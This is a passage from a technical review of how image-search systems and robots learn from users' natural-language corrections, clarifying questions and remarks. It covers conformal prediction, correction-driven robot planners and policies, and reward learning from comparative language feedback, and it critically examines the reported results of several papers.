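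Training can hide such failures too. *Diverse-Intent Multi-Turn Fashion Image Retrieval* (2026) describes a system whose training uses the correct result of each round as the reference image for the next. This keeps early mistakes from disrupting training, but a real shopper has to correct whatever the system found.

### When to ask a question

A system can ask what the user meant instead of waiting for the next correction. In *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction*, Tran, Le and colleagues (2026) argue that a request like "make it more formal" corresponds to a set of images in the collection rather than a single image. They propose that the system work out how large that set is and ask a question if it is too large to show.

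Their method for measuring the region is called conformal prediction. The system first converts its similarity scores into a probability $p(I)$ that each image $I$ is the target. It then goes through past searches whose targets are known and calculates, for each one,

$$V = \sum_{I:\; p(I) \ge p(I^*)} p(I)$$

where $I^*$ is the target. $V$ is the total probability of the target and all the images ranked at least as high. The system finds the threshold that $V$ stayed within in, say, 90% of past searches. For a new search, it collects images from the top of the ranking until their total probability reaches that threshold.

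If new searches resemble the past ones, the collected set will contain the target at least 90% of the time. This coverage guarantee holds even if the system's probabilities are poor, although the sets may then be too large to be useful.

In the lamp catalogue, suppose the user says "like this but smaller" and the system assigns a 50% chance to their also wanting the same price. It divides half the probability among the 4 smaller lamps at that price and the other half among the 28 smaller lamps at other prices. Any set with 90% of the probability must include more than 20 lamps. The system could ask, "Should the price stay the same?" Both answers are equally likely, so a reliable reply provides one bit of information. If the user says yes, only 4 lamps remain, which is few enough for the system designed by Tran and colleagues to show its results, since its limit is five images.

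Like the active variant of WhittleSearch, the system chooses the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, but unlike that variant, it asks nothing when the request is already precise. It estimates the reduction by using a multimodal model to predict how a user would answer for each possible target. The questions are about what to keep, what to change, the viewpoint and the background.

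The paper's reported results cannot yet support this design. In the May 2026 version, the captions of all six results tables include the word "PLACEHOLDER", and the user study compares its participants with figures from those tables.

Some evidence from a related task suggests that one clarification can help a lot. *AQuA* (2026) reports that two small models answered 80% and 73% of 100 highly ambiguous questions about images correctly after receiving a single clarifying hint. But GPT-5 wrote both the hints and the correct answers, so the hints were probably clearer than the replies of a user who is still making up their mind.

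Asking a question also undermines the coverage guarantee, as Tran, Le and colleagues point out in *Show, Don't Ask* (2026). The system set its threshold using the first round of past searches. Only searches with large sets go on to a second round, and they are also shaped by the question the system chose. Second-round searches may therefore differ from those used to set the threshold, so a set that should contain the target 90% of the time may do so less often.

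The follow-up proposes to reweight the past searches so that together they resemble the searches that reach each later round. This restores the guarantee only if the system has an accurate model of how people respond. The follow-up also replaces the written question with a panel of pictures, typically four, from which the user picks the closest. A choice among four equally likely pictures provides two bits of information, twice as much as a yes-or-no answer. According to the follow-up, pictures should help most with differences that are hard to put into words, such as the angle of a photograph. As with pairwise preferences, the user chooses without giving a reason, but from more than two options and only after a correction has narrowed the search.

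The evidence for this version is no stronger. The follow-up compares its coverage results with those of simpler methods, but the figures for those methods are identical to the ones in the first paper's placeholder tables.

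## Robots that change a plan when corrected

To satisfy a correction, a robot has to produce a different motion, which it may not be able to do, whereas an image search system can pick a different item from its catalogue. The robot's designers also have to decide whether a correction should change the cost function that guides a motion planner, the way a joystick moves the arm, or the neural network that chooses the robot's actions. That choice largely determines whether the correction fixes only the current attempt or also prevents the same mistake next time.

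### Adding a sentence to the planner's cost

Many robots plan a motion by minimising a cost, a reward with the sign reversed. Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, use a planner whose cost depends on the distance to the goal and on constraints such as avoiding collisions. Such a planner can get stuck behind an obstacle if every way round it first leads away from the goal. A person watching can see a way round and say "go to the left of the bottle".

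A neural network takes the user's correction, an overhead image and the robot's position, and produces a cost map, which assigns a cost to each location, and a mask, which marks where the map applies. The system multiplies the two and adds the result to the planner's cost. For "go slower" or "stay away from the bottle", the mask covers the whole scene, and the system keeps the new cost permanently as a constraint. For "go to the left of the bottle", the mask marks a path, and the system treats the correction as a temporary subgoal, switching off the original goal until the robot gets close to the subgoal.

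The planner alone failed on 6.4% of simulated tasks. With one correction it solved 81% of these, and with a second it solved 93%. Overall success rose from 94% to 98% and then 99%. The corrections worked so well partly because the planner still had the goal's coordinates. When the researchers described the destination only in words, it succeeded on 29% of the same difficult tasks.

The system followed some remarks much more reliably than others. On tasks that the planner could solve with coordinates, it nearly always followed remarks about speed, simple directions or staying away from an object. But it reached a place "left of" an object only 45% of the time, and "behind" one 20% of the time. On a real robot arm, it followed 17 of 20 newly phrased sentences but handled only 4 of 10 objects that were not in its training data, which contained four objects.

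### Sharing the controls

In *No, to the Right*, Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023) leave the person in charge of the motion and use remarks to change what the joystick does. A joystick has two axes, but a robot's hand can move in three directions and rotate in three ways. The researchers' system, LILAC, learns from demonstrations which movements the joystick should control at each moment:

$$a = Bz$$

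Here $z$ is the joystick's position, $a$ is the resulting movement in six dimensions, and $B$ is a matrix that the system calculates from the user's latest remark and, if relevant, the positions of objects. After the user says "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", the joystick moves the hand towards the book and then the shelf. If the book arrives at the wrong angle, the user can say "tilt down a little bit", and the joystick then controls the tilt. Once the angle is right, the user presses a button to cancel the correction.

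LILAC uses GPT-3, a language model, to identify which remarks depend on the scene. "To the left" means the same movement wherever the objects are, so LILAC can learn it from a single example. The system needed only 50 demonstrations of whole tasks and less than two hours of recorded corrections.

Twelve students tried three systems: LILAC, the same shared control without corrections, and a robot that worked alone after one instruction. Their tasks included opening a drawer and watering a plant, with marbles used in place of water. LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage, and its lead was statistically significant for grasping objects, moving them and finishing the task.

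Some of that advantage may come from better manual control rather than from combining language with the robot's own skills. Cui and colleagues noticed that some participants did most of a task in correction mode, moving the arm along one axis at a time. LILAC processes each remark separately, so it cannot interpret "no, the other way". Because its network doesn't learn from the session, users have to repeat their corrections in the next session.

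### Relabelling the moments before "stop"

A system can prevent a repeated mistake by changing the policy itself. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called OLAF that does this. A user watches the robot, presses a stop button when it goes wrong and types what it should have done, such as "To pickup the tomato sauce, you should move to your left."

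People usually take a second or two to notice a mistake, so OLAF treats the actions just before the person stopped the robot as the bad ones. It gives GPT-4 the remark, the positions of the robot and the objects as numbers, and a list of small movements, each of which is a shift along one axis, a rotation around one axis, or the opening or closing of the gripper. GPT-4 picks the movement that best fits the remark. OLAF adds it to every action in that short period, then retrains the policy to imitate both the altered recording and the original demonstrations.

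Retraining also helps limit a correction to the situations where it applies. OLAF's policy learns to associate the corrected movement with what the robot's cameras showed at the time. A robot that stored "move to the left" as a permanent rule would move the wrong way whenever the sauce was on its right.

The researchers tested OLAF on four simulated tasks, using 50 demonstrations and 100 more runs for each. "Detailed" remarks included a direction, while "short" ones were sentences like "Move closer to the cup."

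| Task | No relabelling | Relabelling, no remark | Short remark | Detailed remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a can | 73.6% | 81.3% | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| Threading | 53.3% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 60.5% |
| Put a square nut on a rod | 41.0% | 44.0% | 48.7% | 59.0% |
| Coffee machine | 16.0% | 45.3% | 47.3% | 51.0% |

Average success rose from 46% without relabelling to 64% with detailed remarks. GPT-4 achieved about half of this gain without any remark, because it could often guess a better action from the positions and the task. The user's stop still helped by showing when the mistake happened. Short remarks added only two percentage points to GPT-4's success rate without remarks, while detailed ones added eight. The version without relabelling was also a weak comparison, because it trained the policy to imitate its own mistakes.

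On a real robot arm, OLAF raised the success rate from 35.3% to 73.5% on one task and from 52.9% to 70.6% on another. In these tests, OLAF and the method it was compared with also learned from a person who took control and physically guided the robot out of trouble, so the robot did not learn from words alone.

OLAF did less well in a later test with a newer kind of policy. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) found in *OOPSIERECOVER* that OLAF generally did worse than simply retraining on the movements of a person who had taken control. The actions the model picked were often inaccurate.

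### What rose by 15 to 45 points

*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses people's remarks both to correct the current run and to improve later ones. Every four seconds, the two-armed robot's high-level policy uses the camera images to choose a phrase, such as "pick up the sponge". A low-level policy turns the phrase and the images into movements. A user can say "stop" and then "move to the left", which temporarily replaces the high-level policy's phrase.

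The system records the remark with the images from that moment. It later retrains the high-level policy on these records so that the policy produces the same correction on its own in a similar situation. The low-level policy doesn't change. After retraining, the high-level policy began to produce phrases like "open the gripper wider" before a second attempt at a grasp. It had rarely done so before, even though its original training data included corrections.

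This retraining raised the success rate by 15 to 45 percentage points across the stages of three tasks, according to the paper's detailed results. The wording in the paper's introduction, "increases performance from 15% to 45%", sounds as if the success rate tripled.

| Task | Success before corrections, by stage | Gain after retraining | Gain with live corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack one, two and three items in a bag | 65%, 20%, 0% | 20–45 points | 25–50 points |
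| Add one, two and three trail-mix ingredients | 55%, 35%, 20% | 15–20 points | 30–45 points |
| Pick up a plate and sponge, then wipe off sweets | 85%, 60% | 15–25 points | 15–25 points |

The robot never packed all three items before the corrections, and afterwards it did so between 20% and 45% of the time. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so a gain of 15 percentage points means three more successes.

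The corrections were also a small addition to a large amount of physical teaching. For bag packing, people had first recorded 1,170 demonstrations containing about 41,500 short segments with spoken descriptions, and the later corrections added about 2,000 segments. The demonstrations included recoveries from mistakes, and when the researchers saw that a robot couldn't follow a correction it needed, they recorded new demonstrations of that correction. The users who gave the later corrections had no background in robotics, but the robot could already make many of the movements they asked for.

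Live corrections show roughly how well the robot could do if its high-level policy always chose good phrases. Shi and colleagues report that retraining came close to this level and conclude that further progress depends on better low-level skills. The trail mix task is a partial exception, because live corrections helped about twice as much as retraining. Spilled nuts are hard to recover, so it helps to have a person warn the robot before it pours.

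### Failures that one sentence can repair

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Retraining such a model for every new kitchen takes a lot of resources, so researchers have looked for ways to correct it without changing its weights.

Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, first sorted the failures of two such models, OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$. Both had been fine-tuned on 40 simulated household tasks, and the researchers tested them on 90 others. One person labelled all 133 pairs of instruction and model in which the model had failed at least once.

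| Kind of failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image, not the middle of the row | 47% | 50% |
| Perception | Takes a can when asked for milk | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches the right object but grasps too high or pushes too weakly | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Finishes the first part and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

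Their correction method targets only execution misalignment. A person watches one failed run and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". GPT-5 mini turns it into an axis, a direction, a size and a period of time. The system then adds a small extra movement, $\delta_t$, to the policy's own action, $a_t$:

$$a_t^{\text{corr}} = a_t + \delta_t$$

The extra movement grows from zero and fades back to zero within the stated period. "Slightly" means 30% to 50% of the largest step the robot's controller allows, and "much" means 80% to 100%. The policy then continues by itself from a position where it is more likely to succeed. The system reuses the same sentence on later attempts at the task.

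In simulation, retrying failed runs with a correction recovered 65 of 139 failures on tasks from the models' training and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. The researchers didn't test retries without corrections, so it's possible that some of these runs would have succeeded anyway. Recovery on unfamiliar tasks was low partly because the researchers wrote corrections for only four of the 13 unfamiliar instructions with execution misalignment.

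The tests on a real arm are more convincing, because the researchers applied the correction on every trial. After they moved the robot's base, it picked up and placed familiar objects in 10 of 30 trials without corrections and in all 30 with them, in each of two set-ups. With a new object, corrections raised the number of successes from 2 to 24 out of 30. The researchers wrote one correction for each group of ten trials that was failing, which took them 40 to 80 seconds. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed in all 30 trials, with or without a correction.

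When GPT-5 mini wrote the corrections from the same videos, it fixed none of the simulated failures, even with up to ten attempts. Kwon and colleagues think the person did better because they could judge how large the error was and when it happened. But the researchers wrote the human corrections themselves, and ordinary users may judge the size and timing of errors less well.

The other three kinds made up more than three-quarters of the failures in the table. An extra push cannot represent the correction "the other bowl", but this is a limit of the method more than of language, since a policy trained to follow corrections might well respond to those words.

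### When the robot lacks the skill

Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, give the example of a robot that can only pick things up and put them down, but is asked to pour from a cup. The policy takes the instruction as input, alongside the camera images. When the policy's weights are frozen, new words can produce a different behaviour only if training has already made that behaviour possible, so no rephrasing of "tilt the cup and pour" will enable this robot to pour.

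An extra push can move the arm in ways the policy would not have chosen, but it lasts only a moment. This is enough to lower a grasp by a few centimetres. Folding a shirt takes a long series of movements, each of which depends on how the cloth has moved, so a policy that can't already fold a shirt won't succeed after a push. The user would have to demonstrate the task, or specify so many small movements that they would be operating the robot by voice.

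An instruction can also fail when the robot has the skill. Instructions have little effect on some policies, while other policies produce very different behavior for two sentences with the same meaning. A user who says "pour" and sees nothing useful happen cannot easily tell whether the robot lacks the skill or needs different wording.

Jeong and colleagues address this by trying out many wordings on the robot and training a language model to produce the ones that work. A second predictor estimates whether changing the instruction will help. Before calibration, the system still changed the instruction in 38.9% of the simulated cases where this made success less likely, and in 61.1% of such cases on a real robot. The researchers then calibrated the system by using conformal prediction to set a stricter threshold. Tran, Le and colleagues proposed the same method for deciding when an image search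 should ask a question. The stricter threshold cut the rates to 9.3% in simulation and 2.2% on the real robot, although here too the method's guarantee doesn't extend to unfamiliar situations.

In these tests, a model rather than a person wrote the instructions. But a frozen policy gets no information about who wrote an instruction, so a user's well-meant rewording could also make things worse.

### Keeping a correction for the next task

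The sentences in the study by Kwon and colleagues do not change the robot's policy, and every new task needs a new sentence. Two other systems from 2026 are designed to retain the information from a correction without retraining the policy.

In the system designed by Bahety and colleagues, the user takes control, shows the robot a better movement and explains the reason, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A multimodal model turns this into a short program with a cost:

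$$C = C_{\text{gate}} \times (C_{\text{correction}} + \lambda C_{\text{task}})$$

The gate is 1 when the correction applies, such as while the robot is placing the mug, and 0 otherwise. $C_{\text{correction}}$ penalises the mistake, here tilting the mug. $C_{\text{task}}$ favours movements that advance the task, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The system checks the program against the recording, where the cost should be higher just before the person took over than while they were fixing the problem. Later, when the gate is 1 and the cost is high enough, the frozen policy proposes several movements. The system predicts the result of each and chooses the one with the lowest cost.

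On three real tasks, the robot completed 61.0% of the stages on average, against 35.1% for the next-best method. In another test, the researchers used one correction to teach the system to avoid a coffee machine's steam handle. They then deliberately steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and it avoided a collision every time. But the system cannot help if none of the proposed movements would fix the problem. The tests also don't show how much the spoken reason contributed, because the user also demonstrated the fix.

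*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vision-language-action model with a program. A language model writes code that calls separate tools for finding objects, planning grasps and moving the arm. After a remark such as "grasp the cup from the top", the language model rewrites the code and saves a general rule in a library, which it reads before later tasks.

Six people taught the robot to stand a cup upright on a table and then a box upright on a shelf. With the rules from an earlier session, the average number of corrections per trial fell from 4.67 to 0.83. When the researchers allowed no corrections on the second task, the robot failed for all six people without the rules and succeeded for four with the rules. The two people for whom it still failed were among the three who had given only one correction on the first task.

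In a separate test on eight tasks, the robot succeeded in 81% of trials after up to five rounds of expert corrections. When a model gave the corrections instead of a person, the average was 38%. Chen and colleagues note that a person can see at once when the gripper lets go too far above a surface, which is difficult to judge from the robot's cameras. $\pi_{0.5}$ averaged 36% without corrections. A correction about where to grasp doesn't help much if the program's grasping tool cannot find a good grip there.

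The systems differ in when a remark takes effect and in what remains afterwards:

| System | Effect on the current run | Effect on later runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Changes the plan | Constraints stay, subgoals expire |
| Cui and colleagues | Changes the joystick's effect | None |
| Liu and colleagues (OLAF) | None, because the user has stopped the robot | Retrained policy |
| Shi and colleagues | Replaces the current phrase | Retrained high-level policy |
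| Kwon and colleagues | None, because the remark comes after a failure | Same extra movement on the same task |
| Bahety and colleagues | The user fixes the problem by hand | Saved cost, also in new scenes |
| Chen and colleagues | None until the next attempt | Saved rule, also for new tasks |

A lasting correction can also disrupt runs that would have succeeded. Kwon and colleagues showed this on a task where a robot puts a mug in a microwave and closes the door. When they applied one correction to all 50 runs, it fixed 5 of the 9 failures but caused 8 of the 41 successful runs to fail.

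## A robot reward learned from remarks

Yang and colleagues use a correction to learn the user's reward function, rather than saving it as a rule or a cost. They also test remarks against pairwise comparisons, with the same people, robot and number of questions. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeats these results and adds a method for choosing which motion to ask about.

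### A remark as a direction

The system represents each motion and each remark as a vector in the same space. Ideally, adding the vector for "move faster" to a motion's vector gives the vector of a similar but faster motion.

Two neural networks produce the vectors. One reads the robot's camera images, its sensor readings and its actions, and turns a whole motion into a vector $\phi$. The other, a pretrained language model called T5, turns a remark into a vector $\psi$. Each training example has two motions, A and B, and a sentence about how B differs from A. The sentence expresses no preference, so a pair can carry the label "move faster" even if every user wants a slow robot. The penalty for each example, called the alignment loss, is

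$$L_{\text{align}} = -\log \sigma\big(\psi \cdot (\phi_B - \phi_A)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The penalty is small when the step from A to B points the same way as the sentence. Suppose the step is (0.5, −0.1) and the vector for "move faster" is (1, 0). The dot product is 0.5, the logistic function turns this into 0.62, and the penalty is 0.47. If the label had been "move slower", with the vector (−1, 0), the penalty would have been 0.97, and training would have moved the vectors to reduce it.

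WhittleSearch also learned from judgements about which of two items has more of a named feature, but it needed a separate ranking function for each feature. Here the language model supplies the direction for a new sentence, so the user doesn't have to choose from a list of features.

A second penalty discourages motion vectors longer than 1 and pushes remark vectors towards a length of 1.

Yang and colleagues tested the space on two simulated tasks, picking up a cube and pressing a button. For motions and sentences that were not in the training data, the dot product had the right sign 84.9% of the time for the cube and 82.9% for the button. When they kept the language model fixed and trained only the motion network, accuracy fell to 76% and 73%.

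### Improving the motion on the screen

The simpler use of the space is to find a better motion straight away. After a remark, the system searches a fixed set of recorded motions for the one, $\phi'$, with the highest value of

$$\frac{\psi \cdot (\phi' - \phi)}{\lVert \phi' \rVert \, \lVert \phi \rVert}$$

where $\phi$ is the motion that the user has just seen. Yang and colleagues describe this as cosine similarity between the remark and the change in the motion. A true cosine would divide by the length of the change, but the published formula divides by the lengths of the two motion vectors.

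The difference affects how the system interprets "like this". Suppose the first number in each vector stands for speed and the second for distance from a hot pan. The user sees a motion at (0.2, 0.5) and says "move faster", represented by the vector (1, 0). One candidate, at (0.7, 0.5), is faster and keeps the same distance. Another, at (0.8, 0.1), is slightly faster than the first but passes close to the pan. A true cosine gives the higher score to the first candidate, 1 to 0.83. The published formula gives the higher score to the second, 1.38 to 1.08, because it doesn't penalise changes the user never asked for.

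Tien, Yang and colleagues (2024) used the same formula in an earlier workshop paper, *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback*, and recognised that following one remark could spoil another feature. They did not see this happen in their simulations, and suspected that the 22 motions the system could choose from were too few for it to show up.

In 100 simulated runs of 15 remarks each, the later version steadily improved the motion but didn't reach the best one available. The system treats every remark separately, so it can go back and forth between two good motions, each time fixing one fault and bringing back the other.

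### Two comparisons from one remark

For each remark so far, the reward learner creates an imaginary improved motion by adding the remark's vector to the vector of the motion shown. It then turns the remarks into comparisons and trains a reward function on them with the Bradley–Terry model.

The first comparison is between the improved motion and the one shown. Yang and colleagues call the penalty for getting this wrong the explicit loss:

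$$L_{\text{explicit}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\phi + \psi) - r(\phi)\big)$$

The second comparison uses pragmatic inference. Since the user could have asked for some other change, the one they chose is probably the most valuable. The system therefore samples $k$ other sentences from its collection, with vectors $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_k$, and treats the user's remark as better than each of them. This gives the implicit loss:

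$$L_{\text{implicit}} = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log \sigma\big(r(\phi + \psi) - r(\phi + \psi_j)\big)$$

Training minimises the sum of the two losses. To see what they measure, take the same motion as before and a reward function that weights speed at 1 and distance at 0.5.

| Motion | Vector | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the user | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.45 |
| After "move faster" | (1.2, 0.5) | 1.45 |
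| After "stay farther from the pan" | (0.2, 1.5) | 0.95 |

If the user says "move faster", the improved motion scores 1 point higher than the one shown, which gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. It scores 0.5 points higher than the motion the other remark would have produced, which gives it a 62% chance. The penalties are 0.31 and 0.47. Training can lower both by giving speed more weight.

The imaginary motion's distance from the pan stays at exactly 0.5, so the reward learner uses a narrow interpretation of "like this", while the search for a better recorded motion uses a broad one.

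In this example, the reward is a simple weighted sum, so "move faster" adds one point of reward whether the robot was crawling or already moving quickly. Yang and colleagues instead use a neural network for the reward, which can learn that moving faster helps only up to a certain speed. But to learn this, it needs some remarks asking for more speed when the robot is below that speed and others asking for less when it is above.

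The implicit loss has a similar weakness. Suppose a user cares far more about avoiding the pan than about speed and sees a slow motion that stays well clear of the pan. The user will say "move faster" because the distance is already fine. The implicit loss treats the remark as evidence that a step in speed improves the reward more than a step in distance. That is true of this motion, but a weighted sum would apply it to every motion, including ones that nearly hit the pan. A neural network can learn to distinguish these cases with enough examples.

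The imaginary motions may also be impossible. Training keeps the vectors of real motions within a length of about 1, and a remark's vector is about that long by itself. The vector of the improved motion in the table has a length of 1.3. The reward network therefore learns partly from points where there are probably no real motions, and its scores for real motions depend on how well what it learns there generalizes.

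### Simulated users with the right vocabulary

To test the method, Yang and colleagues wrote a program that simulates the user. It has a hidden weight for each of several features, such as the arm's height, its speed and its distance from a bottle. For each feature, it multiplies the weight by the gap between the motion shown and the user's ideal motion. It then picks a feature at random, favoring those with larger products, and outputs a random sentence about it. If the only features are speed, with a product of 0.8, and height, with a product of 0.2, the program mentions speed 65% of the time.

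With these users, the system learned faster from remarks than from comparisons on both tasks. Its predictions about which of two motions a user would prefer improved more quickly, and it needed fewer questions to find a motion the user valued highly. Hirota and colleagues found that with comparisons, the motion the system rated highest got worse over time, even while its predictions about ordinary pairs improved. In a separate test of the two losses, using both worked better than using either alone.

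The simulated users suit the method unusually well. They rely on the same hand-made features that the researchers used to label the training pairs, and their sentences came from the same collection. They also tend to mention the most valuable change, as the implicit loss assumes. The test of the two losses therefore shows that the implicit loss helps when its assumption is roughly true. Real people may instead mention the most visible fault or the one that is easiest to describe. In the workshop paper, Tien and colleagues said that the method would need a model of how people choose which feature to mention. The implicit loss is a simple model of this kind, but tests with simulated users built on a similar assumption cannot show whether it is right.

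The comparisons were less informative than they could have been because the system chose each pair at random. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* reports that choosing pairs by how much information they are expected to provide made learning ten times more data-efficient than earlier methods. Bıyık also supervised the research on remarks, but neither paper tests remarks against well-chosen comparisons. In the lamp catalogue, a well-chosen pair gave the system as much information as the word "smaller" did.

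### Ten people, a spoon and a pan

The test with real people used a robot arm in front of a model kitchen. A spoon hung on the wall above a pan on the stove, and the robot had to pick up the spoon without passing over the pan. Ten people each answered 20 questions with remarks and 20 with comparisons; five started with remarks and five with comparisons. After every five questions, the robot performed whichever of 32 recorded motions the learned reward function ranked highest, and the person rated it from 1 to 5.

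Remarks did better than comparisons on most measures. Survey scores, on questions such as how quickly the robot adapted and how much people trusted it, were 23.9% higher on average. Giving a remark took 11.3% less time than making a comparison, even though people had to type, because they watched one motion instead of two. The area under the curve of ratings, which increases with both faster learning and a better final result, was also larger for remarks (p < 0.05).

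The survey also asked people in which respects they found each method satisfactory:

| Respect | Remarks | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

So people found comparisons slower but more convenient, perhaps because pressing a button takes less thought than composing a sentence.

One exception to the general pattern is that the average rating with remarks fell between the fifth and tenth questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the score after five questions may have been too high by chance, because there were only ten people and their ratings varied a lot. They also suggest that people may have been more lenient early on because they had watched the robot only five times, compared with ten times when making comparisons.

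Bıyık describes learning from remarks as "almost 2× faster in wall-clock time" than learning from comparisons. The measured time saving was only 11.3% per question, which would let someone answer about 13% more questions in the same time. The larger figure may refer to the total time needed to learn a user's preferences equally well, but neither paper reports that time.

Two features of the study favoured remarks. The ten participants had just taken part in a study of the first procedure, making up to ten remarks to improve a motion, so they had practised giving remarks but not comparisons. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced some bias. The participants also rated their own experience of machine learning at 4.1 out of 5 on average, so they probably knew better than most people what such a system could interpret.

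The instructions also helped people by suggesting remarks such as "move faster", "avoid the pan better" and "be more adept at picking up the spoon", which correspond to the three features the researchers had used to label the training data. They told people to aim for a robot that picked up the spoon and avoided the pan, so only the speed was left to their own taste. The study is therefore good evidence that remarks work when people know which words to use, but weaker evidence that a robot can learn a preference its designers did not expect.

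A separate experiment also suggests that the choice of words matters. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) asked 26 people to teach a program to follow a path across a grid. Only the people could see the path. A language model turned each comment into rewards for individual squares. After four rounds, comments from people who had received instructions on phrasing led to better results than pairwise comparisons or any other kind of human feedback in the experiment. Without instructions, some people referred to the grey path or the star at its end, which the language model could not interpret. People could also name the squares on the path, which gives more information than a correction like "move faster", so the advantage over comparisons may be smaller for ordinary corrections.

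### Choosing which motion to show

In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the system picked the motion for each question at random. Hirota and colleagues choose the motion expected to draw the most informative remark. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which the reply should reduce the system's uncertainty about the user's reward:

$$I(w; l \mid \tau) = H(l \mid \tau) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(l \mid \tau, w)\big]$$

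Here $\tau$ is the motion, $l$ is the remark, $w$ is the set of reward weights and $H$ is entropy. The first term is high when the system cannot predict the user's remark, and the second is high when even someone who knew the user's weights could not. A motion with many equally serious faults scores badly even though the remark is hard to predict, because a user might complain about any of them and the choice would reveal little about the user's weights. The best motion is one where users with different priorities would each make a different, predictable remark.

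To calculate this, the system needs a model of how people choose their remarks. Hirota and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in a motion's vector, and that the weights and the motion vectors both have a length of about 1. Under these assumptions, the user's ideal motion has the same vector as their weights. The probability of a remark is then proportional to how far it points from the motion shown towards the ideal one:

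$$P(l \mid \tau, w) \propto \psi_l \cdot (w - \phi)$$

If the user still cares twice as much about speed as about distance, the weights are about (0.89, 0.45) when scaled to a length of 1. If the robot shows a motion at (0.2, 0.1), the step to the ideal is (0.69, 0.35). With only two possible remarks, this user says "move faster" 67% of the time and "stay farther from the pan" 33% of the time. If the robot instead shows (0.8, 0.1), which is already almost fast enough, the chance of "move faster" drops to 21%. This model therefore accounts for what the user has just seen, unlike the two losses when the reward is a weighted sum. The formula works only for remarks that point at least partly towards the ideal, because any other remark would get a negative probability.

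The system keeps a sample of plausible weights, updates it after each remark and uses it to pick the next motion. It then trains a neural network on the remarks it has collected, as before. In simulation, this was faster than choosing motions at random, and it did as well as or better than two methods that train several reward models and use the differences between their predictions to choose motions.

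The benefit was less clear with people. Another ten participants gave 20 remarks on motions chosen by the new method and 20 on randomly chosen motions. Survey scores were 8.31% higher with the new method. The area under the rating curve was also larger, but the difference was not statistically significant (p < 0.33). Hirota and colleagues attribute this to the small collection of only 32 motions. With 20 questions each, the two methods must often have shown people the same motions.

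### "Slightly" and "much"

People often say how much they want something to change, and a direction alone cannot express that. The length of a remark's vector doesn't affect the search for a better recorded motion, because doubling it doubles every candidate's score and the same candidate still scores highest. "Slightly faster" and "much faster" can lead to different motions only if their vectors point in different directions.

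The length of a remark's vector affects reward learning. If "slightly faster" had the vector (0.3, 0), the improved motion in the example would be at (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1.2, 0.5). The penalty that pushes remark vectors towards a length of 1 only weakly discourages such short vectors. In simulation its weight was 0.1, so a vector of length 0.3 would incur a penalty of just 0.05.

The larger obstacle is the training data. The sentences for the button task include "Make sure to go much faster, rather than slower", but the researchers put it in the same list as "Move faster." Either sentence can label any pair of motions in which the second is faster, however small the difference. Training therefore doesn't favor a longer vector for "much faster". None of the original sentences contains "slightly", although some of the paraphrases that GPT-3.5 added may.

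A shorter vector would still miss part of the meaning. Someone who asks for "slightly faster" usually implies that much faster would be too fast, but the explicit loss only captures that a small increase would help. If "much faster" had a longer vector and was among the sampled alternatives, the system could learn from the implicit loss that the small increase is better than the large one. The programs that labelled the training pairs had already measured the speed of both motions, so they could also have recorded the size of the difference. Kwon and colleagues used a simpler method in their work on robot failures, treating "slightly" as a fixed range of step sizes.

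### The work before the first remark

A user's 20 remarks are useful only because the system has already learned what remarks mean. Tien and colleagues trained their version on 19,110 labelled pairs, which is every possible pairing of 196 motions. The 192 training motions from the model kitchen allow 18,336 pairs. Each label is a comparison of two motions on a named feature, so part of the efficiency of learning from remarks comes from thousands of earlier comparisons.

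Programs produced these labels, so labeling took little human effort. But the researchers first had to decide which features mattered and write code to measure each one. That work is easier to justify when many people will use the same robot for the same task, since each new user benefits from the same space. A new kitchen may need new data, because the system can only interpret remarks about objects that appeared in its training. Hirota and colleagues suggest that models that can describe images might reduce this work. Their system is also designed for remarks about a single feature, so "faster, but keep away from the pan" would need to be split in two.

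Another approach is to have people compare two options and give a reason for their choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory as Bıyık, describes language alone as often too vague to determine what a person wants. A reason such as "because it picks up the large box" is meant to keep the reward model from learning that the choice depended on something else, such as the box's colour.

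Their system also represents the reason as a direction. It splits each motion's vector into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it. One loss requires the first part to explain the user's choice. The stricter of two versions adds a loss that requires the second part to contribute equally to both motions' rewards, so that colour cannot also explain the choice.

In simulation, the researchers trained reward models on two tasks in which a cube's colour always matched its size, then tested them with the colours swapped. With choices alone, the model preferred the right motion in 60% of pairs for picking up a cube and 82% for placing one. With reasons, the stricter version reached 82% and 94%. When only a quarter of the choices came with a reason, it still reached 78% for picking up. With training on four tasks, reasons improved accuracy for picking up a cube but reduced it from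 91% to 86% for pulling one.

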